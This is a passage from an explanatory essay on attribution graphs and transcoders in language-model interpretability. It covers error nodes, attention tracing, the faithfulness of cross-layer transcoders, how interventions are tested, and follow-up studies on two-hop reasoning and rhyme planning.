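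Engels and colleagues recorded about 247,000 activations from each of several open models and fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation. Any features missing from the dictionary are still present as directions in the activation, so a linear map can recover much of what they contribute to the error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. They call the remainder nonlinear error.

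With the number of active features held fixed, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, and fell somewhat in other layers. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were a little harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they fit the view that nonlinear error contains fewer features left to learn. Nonlinear error does affect the model's behaviour, since leaving it out worsened the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

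A better procedure for choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Autoencoders on the preceding parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error. These numbers may not hold for transcoders, which reconstruct something else. But if transcoder error has a similar component, larger dictionaries alone will not bring the replacement score to 1.

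Engels and colleagues also found that large autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Because the errors cluster on certain inputs, an average score is a poor guide to the error on any particular prompt.

### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

The clusters are likely to include unfamiliar inputs, because a transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs on a sample of text, and nothing in its training makes it accurate on text unlike that sample. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with no error on its training text could have large errors on other text. On an unusual, obfuscated request, nearly all the nodes over the obfuscated words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from. This single case fits the expectation but does not measure how error grows with unfamiliarity.

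Errors matter most for claims that exclude other mechanisms. If a graph has a replacement score of 0.61, supporting such a claim requires knowing what is in the 0.39 that leads back to error nodes. The graph doesn't show whether that part is a slight miscalculation of the features already in the graph or a separate mechanism for which the transcoder has no features.

Lindsey and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found features for the rhyming word active before the line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. They found no such features in the other half, but they say this could be because the model did not plan or because the CLT lacked features for the planned words.

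A safety claim about every possible input is most doubtful for inputs unlike any tested so far, and the graph is likely to leave the most unexplained on those same inputs.

### Why a head attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the original version of the graph, strong edges run from features at the earlier "Sally" straight to the output and to features that promote "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", which was fairly obvious, but not why the attention heads attended to that word rather than to "visiting". Because the edges don't start at error nodes, completeness and replacement both count them as explained. Zhuo and colleagues excluded any prompt that already contained the answer, so their averages don't cover prompts like this one.

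The omission is worse when attention does the difficult part of the task. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model selected 1945, because that happened in the attention layers. The researchers report many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

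In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair. Before a head's attention pattern is final, the head computes a score for each pair of positions:

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

Position q is the one that receives information (the query), position k is the one that might supply it (the key), x is the residual stream at each, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, with activations a and directions v. Multiplying the two sums out gives

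score(q, k) = sum over features i at q and j at k of aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve biases and errors

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. If their activations are 2.0 and 1.5 and the bracket equals 0.4, the pair adds 1.2 to the score. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs per head, so the researchers rank the terms and look at the largest.

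Researchers also need to know which attention heads contributed to a given edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can span several layers and sum over a huge number of routes. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can go through any one head or skip the attention layer, so an edge that crosses three attention layers has 13³ = 2,197 possible routes, without counting the choice of intermediate positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses at most one attention layer, so they can calculate every head's contribution to it.

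With this method, the researchers could explain more of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the following "Sally", where it activates features for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is an aunt's or uncle's name. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

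On the World War II question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features over the text of option B. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing those features there and adding them to another option. The new method therefore explains one more step, but the researchers couldn't work out how the "correct answer" features arise. Features for 1945 and the end of the war seem to contribute, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

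Another of their examples shows that a graph with frozen attention can be misleading. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". With red in place of yellow, it answers "No". In both cases, similar features at the word "banana" feed into the features behind the answer, so they don't explain why the answers differ. The difference comes from which attention heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't, and the two sets affect the answer differently. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

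The method explains the scores but not the whole attention pattern, because a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to one word largely because something lowered the scores of other words, and researchers still have to find such effects by hand. Kamath and colleagues also leave out the role of word order, which would matter if a story mentioned two aunts.

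The repair also makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, so a graph may be even more specific to its prompt than before. The researchers tried two alternatives, one of which was a transcoder-like replacement for the attention layers. Both accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further so that each position attends to few others. To cover 90% of the attribution, this model's graphs needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than those of ordinary GPT-2. CLTs for both versions had replacement scores above 0.80. A simpler graph of the retrained model is good evidence about that model, but the original may do the same task in a more complicated way.

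### Features that were off

Sometimes a model gives a reply because a feature that would have prevented it stayed off. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation turn this group on, so the model declines to answer by default.

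When the user asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, leaving them off or only weakly active. This suppression is part of why the user gets an answer, but an ordinary graph of "Basketball" omits any feature that was fully suppressed. A feature that is off contributes nothing to later nodes, so omitting it doesn't lower the completeness or replacement scores.

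Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0 and gets an input of 3.0 in any conversation. If a familiar name adds −2.5, the pre-activation is 0.5 and the feature is off. If a vaguely familiar name adds only −1.0, the pre-activation is 2.0 and the feature is on. Researchers can calculate this for an inactive feature, but they first have to know which one to examine, and nearly all features in the dictionary are off at any given token.

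Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and looking at features active on at least one of them. They then tested the mechanism in the original model, where activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The mechanism also helps explain a mistake the model made without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

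Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Comparing prompts works when someone can guess which contrast matters. When nobody can, Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones come on. This would find an inactive feature that a single active feature suppresses. But if two active features were each strong enough to keep an inactive feature off, it would stay off when either one was removed, and the search would miss it.

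## Testing the graph against the model itself

A graph with no error nodes could still be wrong about the model. Training rewards a transcoder for producing the right MLP outputs with few active features, and there may be several ways to do that. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model. Completeness and replacement scores don't measure it, so researchers test for it by changing features inside the original model and observing the effects.

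### Right activations, wrong steps

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. Its example is a layer so simple that we know its mechanism exactly. The layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values at each position. A transcoder trained on random inputs to this layer learns the same solution.

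Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, throughout the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responds to this input and produces the whole output at once. The original layer has no such mechanism. Reproducing the layer's method on this input requires three active features, while memorizing the answer requires only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorizing.

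A small change to the input shows how the transcoder differs from the original layer. Suppose the memorized feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2. On the repeated input, the activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and the feature correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If we lower the first input to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 because the feature's activation falls to 0.9. A graph of the repeated input would have no error nodes, yet it would wrongly show each of these outputs depending on all three inputs.

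Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and gives a reason to expect less trouble in practice. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm, and a transcoder similarly has to match the model after every layer. This is less reassuring for a CLT, because a feature at layer 1 can write directly to the output of layer 8 and bypass whatever the model did in between.

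That may have happened on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The CLT graph goes from Copenhagen features at layer 1 to a Denmark feature at layer 8 and omits the back-and-forth between the two that appears in the per-layer graph. Some of this folding is harmless. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information or later additions will drown it out. Folding that repetition into one feature loses little, and a single missing link no longer interrupts the tracing. But an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features is more than repetition, and if it takes place in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful at that point.

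Suppressing the layer-1 Copenhagen features in every layer they write to should make "Denmark" less likely under either account, so it wouldn't show which one is right. A better test would disturb only the exchange in the middle layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests transcoders on a two-layer network whose weights the researchers chose by hand, so its computation is known. The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders did learn the second step. Removing the second-layer neuron from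 the network destroys the answer, so the CLT omitted a step that the network needs.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. Concatenating four decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √4 = 2, while their separate lengths add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers often adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

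The researchers found signs of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the answer came from features in the first two layers. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't prove the graphs are wrong, because nobody knows these models' true circuits.

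One commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two networks could multiply numbers by different methods and still agree on every input. Agreement on every input would be enough to support a claim about outputs alone, but nobody can check every input to a language model. Some questions are also about the steps themselves, such as whether a model did the reasoning it wrote down or only looked up the answer.

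### Constrained patching

To test a graph, researchers change a feature's activation and inject the difference into the original model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, which makes this harder than it sounds. The main method of Ameisen and colleagues, constrained patching, has five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a new activation for it, and a range of layers.
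3. At each layer in the range, multiply the change in activation by the feature's decoder vector for that layer, and add the result to the recorded MLP output. Changing an activation from 2.0 to −2.0, for example, adds −4.0 times the decoder vector.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the model compute the later layers as usual, but with the recorded attention patterns.
5. Compare the later features and the output with those of the undisturbed run.

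Adding the change layer by layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 at layer 2 and 1.0 at layer 3, and the original model computes the layer 3 contribution from the layer 2 contribution. Removing the contribution at layer 2 also removes the one at layer 3, so subtracting another 1.0 at layer 3 would leave −1.0 there instead of 0. Constrained patching avoids this by fixing both layers at values computed in advance.

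The drawback is that the result depends on where the range ends. If it ends early, the experiment leaves out much of what the feature writes. If it ends late, the fixed MLP outputs overwrite the feature's indirect effects. If it includes every layer, the experiment doesn't test how the model's MLPs respond. In the graph for "National Digital Analytics Group", the "Analytics" features affect the answer mainly through features that promote parts of the acronym, at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further.

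The researchers also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features within the range after each change. This method includes indirect effects, but errors accumulate with each round and the test of a particular edge becomes less precise.

### Predictions that could fail

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the word X. If a researcher suppresses A in the original model and B weakens, that is little evidence for the graph. The edge from A to B was calculated by multiplying A's decoder vectors by fixed weights and B's encoder vector, and with attention frozen, the intervention repeats nearly the same calculation. If the patched range ends at B's own layer, B is guaranteed to weaken, so Ameisen and colleagues describe this effect as coming "for free".

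The effects on C and on the probability of X are real tests of the graph because the original model runs its own MLPs between B and C, and these may not respond as the transcoder does. Other features may also become active and compensate for the loss.

Confirming each link separately doesn't confirm the whole chain either. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that causal dependence in neural networks generally doesn't carry along a chain. For example, suppose B has an activation of 3, of which A supplies 1, and C is active whenever B is above 1. Removing B turns C off, but removing A only lowers B to 2, so C stays on. Both links are real, yet C doesn't depend on A on this prompt. The paper also warns that interventions miss causes that are each sufficient on their own, as with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found.

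An experiment on "36+59=" was a more demanding test. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path works out the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of "36" disrupted the whole last-digit path, including parts several steps later, but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that the paths are separate. The final 8 is also the digit that adding 9 to itself would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 of "59" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the experiment doesn't show that the researchers understood the last-digit path completely.

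Freezing attention makes all these tests easier to pass. Normally, changing a feature can also change where later heads attend, and Kamath and colleagues found that where heads attend sometimes decides the answer. Passing a test with frozen attention supports the graph's account of what the heads carried, given where they attended.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Individual experiments can't show how reliable graphs are in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader measurements. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero in turn, patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and recorded how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean its ranking was unrelated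 to the measured one.

This is decent evidence that a strong connection in a graph usually corresponds to a strong effect in the model. But some of the agreement comes from direct effects, which were nearly certain to match. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph shows the right direction for each effect. And it can't detect mechanisms for which the graph has no features.

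The researchers used 20 prompts again to test how well three measures of a feature predicted changes in the model's output. The feature's influence score was a better predictor than its direct edge to the output, which was better than its activation. This suggests that the indirect paths in the graph carry information.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the local replacement model as a whole to the original. They made the same change to both, such as adding a random vector to the residual stream or altering an earlier feature, and measured how the later layers of each responded. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two responses point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two responses of equal size at that angle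 would have a normalized error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the measured responses could differ almost entirely in direction.

Agreement got much worse over later layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model scales it back down, but the local replacement model does not.

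Larger dictionaries also showed signs of slightly worse agreement in direction, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. So a graph's completeness could improve while its faithfulness declined. Per-layer transcoders were not clearly better. Their cosine similarities were similar and their error one layer after the change was smaller, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster.

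These results seem hard to reconcile with the many successful interventions in the case studies. Ameisen and colleagues suspect several factors, and they describe their case-study validation as "very coarse". They usually change a whole supernode at once, check only whether later features and outputs go up or down, and try several ranges of layers before using the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test while being badly wrong about the size of an effect or the contribution of a single feature. Changing many similar features together probably also helps the interventions succeed, because the features' shared effect adds up while some individual errors cancel. The case studies therefore support the broad outline of a mechanism much better than its details.

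### Why features need a hard push

Setting a supernode's features to zero often changes the output too little to notice, though it should remove the whole step if the supernode captured all of it. Ameisen and colleagues usually had to set the features to negative multiples of their original activations instead. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets.

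They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph but that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The patched range may leave out some layers that a feature writes to. Similar features outside the supernode may have the same effect, and error nodes may carry some of the same information.

Suppose a step adds 10 units of support for the word "basketball", of which the chosen features supply 4 and everything else supplies 6. The model will give another answer if support falls below 3. Setting the features to zero leaves 6 units, so the answer stays the same, but multiplying their activations by −1 leaves 6 − 4 = 2 units, so the answer changes. The features are a real part of the mechanism, but they supply less than half of the support.

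In the acronym graph, suppressing the supernode that promotes A as the second letter had little effect at −1 times its normal activation but a visible effect at −5 times. This supernode contained only one feature, compared with six in a similar supernode for D, and much of the A supernode's effect on the answer was indirect.

A hard push also makes the result more difficult to interpret. Setting a feature to −5 times its normal activation puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself. The output could then change through some other route, or because the push disrupts the computation in general. This shows that the feature can affect the answer, but is weaker evidence that it did so at its natural strength. Pushing unrelated features equally hard would help distinguish the feature's own effect from general disruption.

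### A blind test in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in several steps. They trained transcoders for its text and image streams and built graphs that explain one feature at one step. They then changed features during generation and judged the final image.

In some ways this is a harder test than those on language models. The attention layers ran normally during the interventions, and the model's later blocks, which the graphs don't cover, could have undone the effect. For ten of the experiments, people compared images with and without the intervention, choosing from a fixed set of answers without knowing which image was which. Five of these experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well, and the other five had one each.

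Mazur and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which features to change. One experiment tried to correct the model's bias towards particular colours for an object. With the same number of changes allowed, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tend to be active together with the target. The graph therefore provided information that correlation did not. However, a graph could still identify effective features while misdescribing the steps between them.

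In an exploratory search for cases, the researchers looked at roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This makes the success of the published experiments more informative than if they had kept only the successes, but it doesn't show how often an arbitrary graph would suggest a correct hypothesis.

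### Several explanations of one behaviour

Two graphs of the same prompt can have different nodes without contradicting each other. One might use a single feature for "large numbers" where another uses a dozen narrower features that together do the same thing. Olah treats this difference as a question of simplicity, separate from faithfulness. Two graphs contradict each other when they predict different results for the same intervention.

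The study of unfaithful CLTs includes a likely example of unfaithfulness. Gemma 2 completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from the MIT software licence, with "sell". In the graph made with per-layer transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for forms of the word "sell". The prediction relies largely on general grammar, and memory of the licence adds a correction. In the CLT graph, the main features connect mostly to individual words in the prompt, as if the model had simply memorized the text.

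The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them in the original model changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorized. These results favour the grammar explanation, but the researchers found no counterpart to the features in the CLT graph. They acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced a step that the model doesn't use.

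Observing outputs is often not enough to decide between such explanations. *Poking and editing the circuits*, part of a series on a toy network, reports that two candidate circuits remained tied after the researchers compared their behaviour with the full network's. This is partly because comparisons discard information. *How far can observation take us* notes that two language models can agree on the most likely token at every position while giving quite different probabilities to the other tokens.

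Interventions can help decide between explanations that fit equally well, but the result may depend on how researchers intervene. They can remove a component by setting it to zero, replacing it with its average, or giving it the value it has on another prompt. According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), this choice affects which circuit counts as best, and the Mary-and-John circuit looks much less faithful under a more precise test than its original evaluation suggested. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits also change considerably with the sample of inputs and the search settings. It recommends repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit varies.

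Both papers study circuits found by removing components, so their numbers don't apply to attribution graphs. But attribution graphs have similar sources of variation, namely the choice of transcoder, training run and pruning threshold. A simpler model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Researchers train models with few nonzero weights to make them easier to interpret, but *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports evidence that circuits extracted from these models can misrepresent the computation.

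Training might make transcoders more faithful. Olah tried penalizing the transcoder when its output responded to small input changes differently from the original layer's. In his toy example, this removed the memorized feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because neurons that represent several concepts at once add small responses unrelated to the mechanism of interest. For CLTs, one proposal is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to many layers incurs a larger penalty. A commenter who tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

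### What to ask of a claimed validation

- How many steps separate the feature the researchers changed from the effect they measured? With frozen attention, a direct effect is nearly certain to match the graph.
- Did they predict the size of the effect, or only its direction?
- How far beyond its normal activation did they push the feature, and what did an equally large push on unrelated features do?
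- Did they choose the range of layers in advance, or pick the one with the largest effect?
- How many prompts and graphs did they try, and how did they decide which to report?
- Which other explanation would have predicted a different result?

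## Two explanations followed beyond their first prompt

The cases that Lindsey and colleagues traced on single prompts include how a model combines two facts and how it prepares a rhyme. Researchers have since studied these two cases on many more prompts and in other models.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer, here Texas, the bridge entity. The prompt never mentions Texas, so if the model takes both hops, it has to supply the bridge entity itself.

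The graph contains both hops. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and had little effect on the Texas features. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

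They also replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with other places. To substitute California, they first found its features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting a place that was not a US state required stronger activation. This is better evidence than the inhibition results because the graph predicted a specific new answer, and an intervention that merely disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

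However, the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas. The two cities presumably appear together in a lot of text, so a model can learn to associate them directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning exists alongside this shortcut.

The experiments don't measure how much each path contributes. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both paths, since both start there. The California experiment left the "Dallas" features active, so the shortcut was presumably still promoting "Austin" when the model said "Sacramento". This shows that the two-step path can override the shortcut, but only at a strength the researchers chose.

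Both paths give the right answer on this prompt, so it hardly matters how much each contributes. But if Texas moved its capital to Houston and a developer retrained the model on that one fact, the model would start answering "Houston" if it reasons through Texas and keep answering "Austin" if it relies on the shortcut. The balance can also change from prompt to prompt. The model may have no shortcut for a small town that is rarely mentioned with its state capital, while for a famous pair of cities the answer might come almost entirely from the shortcut. The model would answer correctly in both cases, so we can't infer from the Dallas graph how it answers questions of this type in general.

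### How often models combine two facts

Asking a model many two-hop questions is the obvious test, but the model could answer correctly by using a shortcut. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear together, or because it is a common answer to questions about the Olympics. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Such a filter is approximate because outsiders can't search the training data of most models.

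*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gained tighter control by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no earlier text could have connected. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. The successes are strong evidence that models can do both hops internally. The failures suggest that training a model on two facts isn't enough, and that how it learned them also matters.

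More recent models do better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published results on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning:

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
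| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Very few texts can connect Tesla's age at death with radon, so most of these successes probably didn't come from memorized associations. Progress wasn't uniform, as Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. But these success rates don't show what happened inside the models.

Some studies do examine the model's internal computation. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they checked whether describing him indirectly, rather than describing someone else, increased the model's internal recall of him. To test the second, they checked whether increasing that recall helped the model use what it knew about his mother.

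"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" reports the two-hop pathway in more than 80% of prompts for certain types of relation. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial for the first hop and only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) points to the same weakness. It reviews evidence that models often fail two-hop questions even when they know both facts, and that later layers often don't use a bridge entity the model has correctly retrieved. So active "Texas" features in a graph don't by themselves show that the answer depended on Texas.

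It is also unclear whether the hops always happen in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words, to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be read out on questions the model had answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge became readable at the end of the subject (the "Dallas" of the question) around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10. This is the order one would expect from the Dallas graph.

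With four hops, the entities no longer became readable in the order of the hops. The answer was already readable at the end of the question around layer 4, while the first intermediate entity became readable around layer 6 at the subject and around layer 19 at the end of the question. A model that worked through the hops one by one should not show this pattern. Shortcuts could produce it, or an early guess that later layers confirm. Some of the readable entities may also have played no part in the answer.

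The closest follow-up to the Dallas graph is Patel, Zhang and Hu's *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). They wrote 100 questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the bridge and 50 with a country, and built a graph of each in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They then had a language model label the features and group them into supernodes. Its groupings included a supernode for the bridge in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found that two contained bridge features the language model had failed to group, so only one pruned graph had no bridge features.

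Setting the bridge features to zero generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This was also true on questions the model had got wrong. So on at least some of those questions, the model had retrieved the bridge and the bridge was helping, but not enough to produce the right answer.

I put more weight on this result than on any single graph because it covers all 50 states and includes a causal check. But it doesn't settle the issue of shortcuts, because the 97 could include questions where the bridge supplied a tenth of the support for the answer and a direct association supplied the rest.

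### A "rabbit" on the line break

In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a target word and choosing a rhyme when it reached the end.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. At that line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. These activated "say 'rabbit'" features at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features on the line break are ordinary features for the word and are not specific to planning.

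To test the location, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at each position in the prompt in turn. The intervention affected the final word only when made at the line break. The suppression could hardly have worked anywhere else, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there. The addition is the informative part of the test, because the researchers could add "green" at any position. The published position test covers only this poem.

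A model could choose its rhyme early and still write the rest of the line without regard to it. So the researchers also built a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. In this graph, the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which leads up to the other candidate. They then let the model rewrite the whole line 500 times per experiment, and found that the structure of the sentence changed to fit the new ending.

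Beyond the carrot poem, the researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem opens with "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, the model continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line but leads naturally to the injected word.

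If the 25 poems and two words count as 50 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 56% to 81%. Two trials on the same poem are probably not fully independent. In the worst case, both injections always succeed or fail together, which leaves effectively 25 trials and widens the interval to about 50% to 84%.

The 70% measures how often a planned word takes effect once someone has inserted it, not how often the model plans by itself. The "about half" is the relevant number for how often the model plans by itself, but it is much harder to interpret.

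In the other half, the model may have no plan, or it may have a plan that the cross-layer transcoder has no feature for, and the graph can look the same in both cases. Suppose the model plans "night" at the line break, but the transcoder has no feature for a planned "night". The plan still affects the last word, so the graph shows its influence as coming from an error node at the line break. If the model has no plan, the line break probably still has an error node, carrying information about the topic or the metre. Both graphs then show some unexplained influence from the line break and no planned word.

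A plan could also be spread over features that nobody would recognize as a plan. The full graph for the carrot poem includes features for words containing an "ab" sound. If a poem's graph had only features like these, a reader might reasonably count the poem as unplanned.

Researchers can separate the two possibilities without using features, by copying in the model's entire state at the line break from another poem and checking whether the model's rhyme changes to match that poem. If it does, the state at the line break carries information about the rhyme, regardless of what the transcoder shows.

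### Do other models plan?

Anthropic's model and transcoder are proprietary, so other groups must look for planning in open models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) says the original finding remains "a single-lab observation" until someone reproduces it with independent models and tools. Results so far conflict, partly because the studies test for different things.

Most of them separate two conditions. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, or some property of it, and this representation causes the word to appear. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. The carrot poem met both.

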